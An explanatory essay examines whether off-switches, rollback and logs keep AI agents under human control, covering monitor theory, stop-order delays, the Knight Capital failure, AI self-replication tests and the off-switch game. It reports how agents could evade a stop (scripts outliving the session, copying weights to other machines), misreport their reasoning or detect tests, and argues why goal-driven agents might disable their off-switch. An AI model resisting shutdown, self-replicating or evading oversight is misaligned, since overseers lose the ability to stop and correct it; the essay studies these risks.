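# Do off-switches, undo functions and logs keep AI systems under human control?

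## What are off-switches, undo functions and logs supposed to guarantee?

AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The people who build and run an agent can usually stop it with an off-switch, meaning anything that halts it, from a button in an app to the power supply of a data centre. They can usually also undo some of what the agent did by restoring an earlier state, and keep a log, which is a stored record of its actions in order. Developers, researchers and lawmakers often treat these abilities as a safety guarantee that somebody can see any mistake an agent makes, stop the agent and reverse the mistake.

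How much of that is true depends on what exactly people stop, restore and record.

### One agent at work

Suppose an employee at a wholesaler asks an AI agent to close the accounts of customers whose contracts have ended. The agent has to read a folder of contracts, mark those accounts as closed in the customer database, and email each of those customers a notice.

The core of the agent is a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short instruction in an agreed format, such as "set account 1182 to closed". Another piece of software, the harness, carries out the tool call and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia,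 2026) uses "harness" for all the code that runs between one call of the model and the next, including code that shortens a long history and code that reads and writes the agent's memory.

The harness usually writes the log as well. The log of a single run, called the transcript, contains the employee's request, the model's reasoning text, every tool call and every result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that people can restore, such as the wholesaler's nightly copy of the customer database.

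Now suppose the agent mistakes renewal dates for end dates. By the time an employee notices, it has sent 150 emails and closed 400 accounts that should have stayed open.

### Three things to erase, three things to record

The employee first ends the running process, so it makes no further tool calls. But the weights are still on a disk, and anyone with access can start a new run a minute later. The 400 accounts also remain closed.

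A more drastic step is to erase the model, or its memory. Deleting a model for good means deleting every copy of its weights, which nobody can do once a developer has published them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Usually people want to erase something smaller. The wholesaler wants the next run to start without the false idea about dates, which may be stored in several places. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish the working context (the text that the model is currently processing), the session history (the full transcript of the run) and the persistent memory that carries over from one run to the next. Servers also keep intermediate numbers from text they have already processed, to avoid repeating the work. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit, across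 seven families of open-weight models, in which such numbers left over from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored numbers fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly where a server keeps a session alive after the abort, so 25 in 63 is not an estimate for agents in general, but the audit does show that a passage can still influence a model's decisions after it has been deleted.

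Reversing or cancelling an agent's action does not necessarily undo its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied. The wholesaler can restore the database from last night's checkpoint, though it would lose any legitimate changes made since then, but it can't remove the 150 emails from other people's inboxes. It can only compensate for those with a later action that makes up for the earlier one without restoring the earlier state, such as an apology or perhaps a discount. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint combined with compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect.

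Someone could therefore delete the entire model without affecting any of the emails. If they restore the database but forget to end the process, the agent may close the same accounts again.

Records can similarly be divided into logs of actions and reasoning text. A log of actions contains the tool calls and their results, so the employee can see that account 1182 closed at 10:42. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before it answers or acts. It may contain the sentence where the model mistook a renewal date for an end date, so it is the obvious place to look for the cause. But the same model wrote that text, and Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They therefore have the harness write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify.

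Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). They are part of the model's computation, while the reasoning text is at best a description of it, but nobody can read activations the way they read a sentence. Ordinary transcripts omit them, as does Bengio and colleagues' list of what developers should log, which includes inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces.

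### From Turing to the Singapore Consensus

Early versions of all three powers appear in two texts by the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) imagined a machine that a schoolmaster would educate. Its memory would be a chronological list of everything said to it or by it and of its moves in games. At a late stage, the list would also include parts of the machine's own configuration, so that it would begin to "remember what its thoughts had been". If the mechanic suspected a fault, he could return the machine to an earlier position and have the schoolmaster repeat the lessons from there. The list amounts to a log and the mechanic's reset to a rollback, although Turing had other uses for them. The machine would consult the list to choose its next move, and the rule about the mechanic was meant to show that he was not the source of the machine's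 intelligence.

In a BBC radio lecture of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this in passing while making the point that humanity would still feel humbled, and he did not discuss how anyone would recognise a strategic moment.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. Checkers programs of the time could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that a machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it did so, and that criticism is useless by then. He compared the human position to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which patients have sound muscles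 but fall over because they get no information about where their limbs are. With a machine that handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

In his best example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the story prevents the owner from stopping the factory during those six months, but he sees no reason to.

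Wiener's distinction between being able to act and knowing when to act reappears in the companion report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For auditability, Bengio and colleagues require that an agent's decisions and actions "remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after a run. For interruptibility, which includes undo, they require that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. They list legibility separately because people may be able to reconstruct what an agent did without understanding it.

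They also limit their controls to agents that are faulty, compromised or misused, leaving out agents that work exactly as engineered and competently pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent might resist being switched off, a possibility that researchers have studied with the off-switch game, a small game-theory model.

### The case for the guarantee

Nobody can test an agent against every situation it will meet, and if Wiener was right, people will often fail to understand a fast machine while it is working. The best argument for off-switches, undo and logs is that they let a company tolerate an agent that may be unreliable and whose reasoning may be opaque. If the employee sees the first wrong closure within a minute, halts the agent and reopens the account, the company loses a few minutes of work.

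The company should respond the same way whether the mistake came from a misread date, a hostile instruction hidden in a contract, or a flaw from training. Afterwards, the log helps the company find and fix the cause.

Software engineers already build systems that can undo changes. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, compares its approach to databases, which can roll back a transaction that broke a rule, and to journaling file systems, which can recover from an interrupted write. Before any destructive action, the system saves enough state to reverse it, so that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." *Parallax* doesn't extend this assurance to actions with side effects outside that domain, such as the wholesaler's emails, and recommends that a human approve them beforehand.

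Being able to reverse an AI system's actions also saves people's attention. People who must approve every step tend to start approving without looking, which Bengio and colleagues call approval fatigue. A company that can reverse database edits needs approval only for the emails, and its employee may then read what he approves.

I think of no cheaper way to make unreliable

 software useful, and the argument is sound as far as it goes.

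### Five conditions

Off-switches, undo functions and logs guarantee human control only to the extent that an employee actually sees a mistake, stops it and restores what it changed. Five conditions must all hold for the same mistake for this to happen.

1. The record is complete and true. Every action that matters has an entry, and the entries match what happened. Cryptographic methods can expose later changes to an entry, but Shah and Kathrotia concede that an attacker may still steer the agent onto a channel that nobody logs.
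2. Someone reads the record and understands it in time. For the wholesaler, "in time" means before the next batch of emails goes out, which may be a matter of seconds.
3. The stop order works and reaches everything. If the agent has passed half the customer list to a helper agent, halting only the first leaves the helper sending emails.
4. People can reverse the earlier effects. This depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as a "declared recovery contract", for which the deployment has to supply the backups and recovery commands. A company with a recent checkpoint can reverse a database edit that would be permanent at a company without one.
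5. Those who hold the switch use it. Stopping costs money, and an employee with only a suspicion may wait for more evidence. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign group's proposal, describes the switch mainly as a set of procedures and suggests regular drills, for instance a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months. A bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, though Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who should give such orders, and when.

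A guarantee means that the bad outcome cannot happen while the stated conditions hold, and that people have good reason to believe they hold. Reducing risk only makes the bad outcome less frequent or less damaging. Off-switches, undo functions and logs need all five conditions to provide a guarantee, but they can reduce risk even when some of the conditions fail. For example, a stop order that comes too late for 150 customers still protects the rest.

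If each of the five conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). Anthropic uses the same calculation for agents that have to succeed on every attempt. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. For all five conditions to hold together 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99% of the time.

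Suppose a mistake does 100 units of damage if any condition fails and 1 unit if all five hold. (These numbers are invented, and they are too harsh, since partial control also limits damage.) The average mistake then does 100 units of damage with no controls and 1 unit under a true guarantee. If all five conditions hold 77% of the time, the average is 0.774 × 1 + 0.226 × 100, or about 23 units, which is much better than having no controls but still 23 times the damage under a guarantee. A company that believes it has a guarantee may also give its agent more dangerous work. If a mistake in that work does more than about 440 units of damage when a condition fails, the company is worse off than it was with the old tasks and no controls, assuming the agent errs equally often.

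The conditions are probably not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. The same harness may write the log and carry out the stop order, so if it is compromised, both can fail. Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude that case from what their design can handle. Delay also links the conditions, because if someone reads the log late, more emails will have gone out and less can be reversed.

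If each of the five conditions holds 95% of the time, all five hold together between 75% of the time, when failures never coincide, and 95%, when they always do. Clustered failures can raise this average while hiding days when the five conditions rarely hold together. Suppose each condition holds 99% of the time on nine days out of ten, and 59% on the tenth, when an attack or a flood of actions strains all five at once. Each still averages 95%. If the conditions are independent within each day, all five hold together about 86% of the time overall, compared with 77% if failures were fully independent, but only about 7% of the time on the tenth day.

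## What can an off-switch stop if the AI does not resist?

This section assumes that the agent never hides its actions or interferes with the switch, and that it halts as soon as a stop order arrives. Whether a capable agent would behave like that is a separate question. Even with a cooperative agent, a stop order can come too late, miss some of the running processes, or halt a machine when halting is dangerous. There are also rules that halting cannot enforce, however early it happens, and computer scientists worked out which ones long before today's AI agents existed.

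### Rules that halting can enforce

Firewalls and operating systems protect computers by monitoring programs and stopping them when they are about to break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules such a mechanism can enforce. His monitor observes every step a program has taken and the step it is about to take, and can either allow that step or terminate the program. It has no information about what the program would do later, or what it would have done with different inputs.

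Schneider proves that such a monitor can only enforce rules that meet three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run of the program without comparing it with other runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step may repair the violation, because the program could end before the repair. Every run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which informally means rules that some bad thing never happens. If P(σ) means that the run σ obeys the rule, then P is a safety property when the following holds:

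Every run that violates property P has a finite opening part such that any run starting with that part also violates P.

For the wholesaler's agent, "never close an account that has no contract in the folder" is a safety property. The agent violates it at the step where it closes such an account, and nothing it does afterwards changes that.

A monitor that can only halt an agent can't enforce a rule such as "Eventually send a notice to every customer whose account you closed." However long the agent has gone without sending a notice, it could still send it, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it should halt the agent. Halting would only ensure that the customer never gets the notice. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run can still satisfy it. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop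 the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

A monitor cannot enforce a deadline such as "send the notice within an hour" by halting the agent, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. The deadline is still a safety property, since there is a definite moment at which it is violated. If the company counted the deadline in the agent's steps instead of minutes, a monitor could enforce it by halting the agent just before the limit, but the customer would still not have the notice.

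Halting an agent can never break a safety property, except for a deadline on a real clock, and an agent that nobody ever starts satisfies every other safety property that can be satisfied. This makes the off-switch look safer than it is, because much of what people want from an agent is that it do something eventually or by a set time.

### An agent that must not email out a file

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where it allows every step, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. There it allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates the program before the message leaves.

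This monitor is useless for the wholesaler. The agent has to read the contracts and then email the customers, so the monitor would halt it at the first legitimate notice. The company wants to stop emails from revealing confidential details in the contracts. A monitor could compare each email with the files and terminate the agent if they match, which would catch an attached contract or a pasted paragraph but miss a paraphrase.

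The monitor would also miss leaks that depend on what the agent would have written in other runs, which the monitor never sees. Suppose the agent writes to a customer, "We will be in touch on Tuesday." If it would have written that whatever the contract said, the email reveals nothing. If it writes "Tuesday" to customers who have a discount and "Thursday" to everyone else, the same sentence reveals who has a discount. No monitor of this kind can therefore enforce rules about information flow exactly. As Schneider points out, mechanisms that purport to prevent leaks enforce some stricter rule, such as a ban on all sending, which may also halt harmless runs.

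Even the simple ban works only if somebody has found every way of sending. Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with a command line can send text by uploading it to a website, including it in a web address it requests, or adding it to a shared code repository. It can also pass the text to a helper agent whose own monitor is still in the "no file read" state. The monitor must also be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that could overwrite the monitor's state could reset it to "no file read" after reading a file.

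A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed monitors that can also hold back a program's actions or insert actions on its behalf. They proved that these monitors can enforce everything a halting monitor can, plus some liveness properties.

In one of their examples, a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. A halting monitor can't enforce this because the first action comes before the audit, so the monitor must either terminate the program immediately or let an unaudited action through. The stronger monitor holds the action back and signals to the program that it succeeded. When the audit happens, the monitor releases the held actions in order. If the audit never happens, none of them take effect.

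The wholesaler could do the same. A monitor would hold the account closures and notices in a queue until a second program had checked each closure against the contract's end date. The misread renewal dates would then have done no damage, provided the second program read the dates correctly.

This method works for rules that allow an endless run exactly when the run keeps returning to points where everything so far complies with the rule. At each such point, the monitor can empty its queue. Ligatti and colleagues call these rules infinite renewal properties. Their example of a reasonable-sounding rule that does not qualify is that a program must eventually release every resource it has taken. With two or more resources, a program can follow this rule while always holding at least one, so the monitor may never reach a point where it can empty its queue.

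A monitor that holds back an email can't see the reply before it approves or blocks the email. Notices to customers can wait in a queue for an hour, but an agent negotiating with a supplier needs real replies to continue. The stronger monitor also still checks one run at a time, so it is no better at detecting the Tuesday code.

### Does a switch have to predict the AI?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that containing a sufficiently intelligent machine is mathematically impossible. The argument is based on the halting problem, the task of determining for any program and input whether the program will eventually finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for all programs.

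Suppose a checker, Harm(R, D), could always determine correctly whether running any program R on any input D would harm humans. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, carries out an operation that harms humans. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so applying the checker to it would show whether T finishes. No procedure can determine that for every T and I, so such a checker cannot exist.

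Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which they define as blocking the machine if it will do harm and letting it run otherwise. They concede that approximate solutions are possible, and that people could make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero. They also note that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety.

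*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies that the proof rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also says that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs", although it reports that attempts to confine powerful AI are unlikely to succeed.

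CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This suggestion is a poor fit for current agents, because an agent with a command line routinely writes and runs new programs.

A better defence of the off-switch is that it does not need to predict anything. Suppose Schneider's monitor runs the program from the proof. If T never finishes, no harm occurs. If T does finish, the next step is the harmful operation, and the monitor terminates the program before that step. This works without knowing in advance whether T will finish, because the monitor only has to check the next step. The impossibility result concerns judging the whole run before it starts.

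But it does have to recognise that step as harmful. The proof makes this easy by assuming an explicit operation that harms humans. In practice, the command that closes account 1182 is the same whether the customer's contract has ended or has just been renewed. CSER likewise grants that the consequences of complex programs can be hard to foresee even when no theorem rules out predicting them. So the halting problem doesn't make off-switches impossible, but it is hard in practice for a person or program to notice that an ordinary-looking step is wrong.

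### How much happens before the stop

The monitors in these theorems act before the forbidden step. A person who reads a log acts after it, and usually after many more like it. If the agent takes r harmful actions per minute, the number of harmful actions before it stops is

N = r × (detection delay + decision delay + propagation delay).

The detection delay lasts until somebody notices a problem. The decision delay lasts until someone with the authority to stop the agent gives the order. The propagation delay lasts until the order reaches everything that is running.

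Suppose an agent takes 10 irreversible actions a minute, and the delays are 30, 15 and 5 minutes. The agent then takes 10 × 50 = 500 actions before it stops. What people usually picture as the off-switch accounts for only the last 5 minutes. Each of the other rows below changes one thing, except the row for an automatic trigger, which removes most of the detection delay and all of the decision delay.

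| Arrangement | Delay that counts | Irreversible actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 50 minutes | 500 |
| Instant propagation | 45 minutes | 450 |
| Detection in 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 350 |
| A monitor holds each action back for 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 200 |
| An automatic trigger detects the fault in 1 minute and gives the order itself | 6 minutes | 60 |

A perfect off-switch prevents 50 of 500 actions. Holding each action back for half an hour prevents 300, even though nobody notices or decides any faster, because the stop order cancels whatever is still in the queue. The delay also makes the agent's correct actions half an hour late.

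The formula assumes a constant rate, so it understates the benefit of a fast off-switch when the rate is growing. If the agent starts helpers, and the rate begins at 10 actions a minute and doubles every 10 minutes, they take about 3,120 actions in 45 minutes and about 4,470 in 50. The last five minutes then account for 30% of the harm, compared with 10% at a constant rate. Detection still matters more, because noticing the problem a minute sooner also means stopping the agent a minute sooner.

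These delays proved costly for Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The software was an automatic order router that contained no AI and could not resist being stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The SEC found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it.

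When Knight still used the old function, a counter stopped it once the market had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. So when customers' orders arrived with the reused flag, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

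Knight had evidence of the fault before the harm began. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the router and named the disabled function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also lagged and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

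People had noticed that something was wrong, but the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Before it understood the fault, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers as well, spreading the fault from one server to eight.

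A halting monitor would have easily stopped this. "Never trade more shares than the customer ordered" is a safety property, and the forgotten counter had once enforced it. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

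In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid, who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, says people need time, knowledge and skill to intervene. Their knowledge should come from a source other than the system they are supervising, because otherwise they may just click "OK" on whatever it proposes. Their skill fades if they rarely use it. Where people don't have enough time, McDermid recommends an automated off-switch, like the rules that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Its designers need good evidence beforehand that it will detect trouble reliably and act fast enough.

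An automatic trigger for stopping an AI agent is easy to build when the fault shows up as an unusual number, such as 400 account closures in an hour instead of the usual 20. It is much harder to build when the agent closes the usual number of accounts but chooses the wrong ones.

### What the stop order reaches

An employee who ends the agent's process stops only that instance. If another department is running the same agent on a different part of the customer list, the second instance continues, using the same model and quite possibly misreading renewal dates in the same way.

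An agent with a command line can also start programs that outlive it. If it has scheduled a script to send the remaining notices at six in the evening and the employee halts it at five, the notices still go out. Schneider's results assume that the monitor has enough control over its target to prevent any further steps. To meet that assumption with an agent, a company has to track everything the agent has started and cancel the passwords and access keys it was using, because a script with a valid key keeps working.

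Copies of the model itself are harder to stop. A language model normally can't read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, but an agent with access to the file system could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT run on servers that the developer controls or rents, and a customer's agent only exchanges text with them. The developer can stop all these agents at once by refusing their requests, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. Once a developer has published the weights, there is no central place to shut off every copy, and an order from the developer or a government may not reach all of them.

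People can copy a model's weights whenever they like, and researchers have been testing for several years whether AI agents can do it without help. *RepliBench*, a test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits the job into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. The five leading models it tested succeeded at many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. AISI cautions that passing every task would not prove that a model can replicate itself from start to finish. AISI later found that models in controlled environments increasingly show some of the necessary abilities, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the replication tasks "simplified".

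In May 2026, the American group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested whether agents could break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy to answer requests, with no human help after the first instruction. A Croatian news report, tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, gives the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. In one run, the smaller Qwen model spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

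Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen rather than of themselves because, as Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports, their own files are not publicly available. The success rates also seem to leave out runs in which the model refused. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 40 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 82 for GPT-5.4, with 36 non-refusals for each. Claude's rate of 81% fits 29 successes out of 36, but no whole number out of 40. If GPT-5.4's rate was calculated the same way, it succeeded in about 12 of all 82 runs, or 15%.

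Palisade had also planted security flaws in the target machines. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a company with even moderate monitoring to fare much better. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The tests show that an AI can now carry out the separate steps of copying itself in sequence when defences are weak. They do not support the stronger claim, made in the same article by Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

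If Anthropic stopped serving Claude, the copy of Qwen that Claude installed would keep running, because it is on another machine and does not depend on Anthropic. People usually describe the Qwen installation as reassuring because Claude's weights stayed where they were, but it is less reassuring for someone holding the off-switch.

Anthropic has since published its own tests. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the entire process in a simplified setting with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (individual weights) struggled to finish it. Anthropic still thinks small models may be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, KSL reports in its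 version of the story. If this forecast came true, O'Reilly's point about conspicuous transfers would be somewhat weaker, since small models make small files and few households monitor these devices.

An AI is harder to stop once it has copied itself. In Palisade's chain of four computers, the model reached a new machine about every 54 minutes. An operator with the 50-minute delay from the earlier example would only just catch it before the first copy was running. After that, the operator has to find every copy. If a stop order has a 99% chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others, it reaches all of 100 copies only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366), and a single remaining copy may be able to start again. Real failures would not be independent, since copies on rented servers are easy to trace through the provider, unlike copies on strangers' home computers.

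### When off is not a safe state

An off-switch is only useful if the system is safe once it is off. McDermid distinguishes machines that people can simply turn off from machines that must first reach a "minimum risk state". A self-driving car on a motorway has to keep working for perhaps a few tens of seconds while it slows down and pulls over. A ship without a crew may have to keep working for several days to reach port, or hold its position until a rescue mission arrives.

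Halting can't enforce rules such as "eventually reach port", which is a liveness property, or "brake within two seconds", which is a real-time deadline, and it can easily break them. McDermid considers systems with such rules the hardest to vouch for. Designers have to show that such a system will keep operating safely while parts of it are failing, possibly including the AI that caused the alarm.

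Software agents have milder versions of the same problem. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. An agent moving customer records between two databases will lose a record if someone halts it after it deletes the record from the old database but before it writes it to the new one. A monitor that can hold actions back can prevent this by releasing both steps together or neither, whereas nobody can hold back the traffic around the car.

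Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, object to relying on off-switches even when switching the system off is safe. They assume for the sake of argument that engineers can build a button that an AI system will not resist, and ask when anyone would press it. If people wait until the system misbehaves, some harm has already happened, and the proposals for such buttons include no estimate of how much. If people want to press it earlier, they need a way to tell that the system is about to misbehave, which a button does not provide. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a button "should be just one form of back-up, not the safeguard entire".

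They propose testing the system continually while it operates, by presenting it with simulated situations and checking its decisions. The system must not be able to distinguish these tests from real work. They cite Volkswagen, whose engineers built cars that adjusted their emissions when they detected a test. The example also shows how hard this requirement is to meet. An agent that reads everything put in front of it has plenty of material for guessing that a customer database is fake. Simulated tests can find faults before the agent touches a real account, which an off-switch cannot do, but they find only the faults that the simulated situations happen to trigger.

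The objection is strongest for fast agents whose actions nobody can reverse. Stopping an agent after 50 minutes still prevents everything it would have done later, which for a slow agent may be nearly all the harm. But if a company wants no more than 50 irreversible mistakes from an agent that makes 10 a minute, it has five minutes to detect the problem, decide to stop the agent and deliver the stop order, and in the example delivery alone takes five minutes.

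## Would an AI agent let itself be switched off?

In the cases discussed so far, the agent always stopped when someone told it to. But an agent with access to a command line could ignore the order or interfere with the mechanism meant to carry it out. Its goal could give it a reason to do so, even if that goal doesn't include survival.

### Why almost any goal will do

Suppose the wholesaler scores its agent by the number of expired accounts it closes before evening. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected score, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It has closed 100 of 400 accounts, and there is a 30% chance that the employee will halt it now. If it leaves the off-switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 100 = 310 closures. If it disables the switch, it can expect 400, so it picks that plan. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts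 it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent disables the switch because it can't close accounts while it is off, not because it wishes to survive.

The same arithmetic applies to most other goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or try to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Trying to get it pressed is also a problem, because an agent that expects a better score when it is off will switch itself off and do no work. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to influence whether the button is pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

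Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider agents that learn their goals in training. Training covers only some situations, so many goals fit the agent's behaviour there. Some of these goals may favour shutdown in a new situation. For each one, another goal fits the training just as well but swaps the value of being off with the value of a state the agent could keep returning to. An agent with this second goal will avoid shutdown if it cares enough about the future, because it can collect the higher value repeatedly. If the agent could keep returning to many different states, most of the goals that fit the training lead it to stay on.

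All of this describes agents that maximise something. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents do this, but concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a maximising rule.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a different kind of goal. The agent tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It has one possible action, which it can take at once or propose to the person, waiting while they either approve it or switch the agent off. The agent can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. Taking the action at once counts as bypassing the off-switch, whether the agent has sabotaged the switch or just not waited.

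If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because she lets good actions through and blocks bad ones. Real people do err. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability p and −20 otherwise, and she judges it wrongly with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Then

acting = 10p − 20(1 − p)

deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

Deferring earns 10 when the action is good and she approves it, and loses 20 when it is bad and she approves it by mistake. If she says no, the result is 0.

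| Agent's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Agent defers while e is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

An agent that is 80% sure its action is right has good reason to wait for a human's decision, even if that human is a rather poor judge. At 99%, it waits only if the human is wrong less than about one time in fifty.

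If the agent's 99% estimate is accurate, it is right not to wait. With a person who errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.7 on average and deferring about 9.4. But if the action is really good only 80% of the time, acting is worth 4 and deferring 7.4. The agent still acts, because it decides by its own estimate. An agent that has misread 400 renewal dates and is certain about all of them therefore has almost no reason to wait for the employee, even though he needs to stop it.

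Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. An agent that is certain what the person wants will defer only if she never errs. Where the agent's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × Pr(C)

where R measures how strongly the person's approval rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty in the agent and good judgement in the person push Δ up. Confidence that the action is very good pushes it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes as it should be: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

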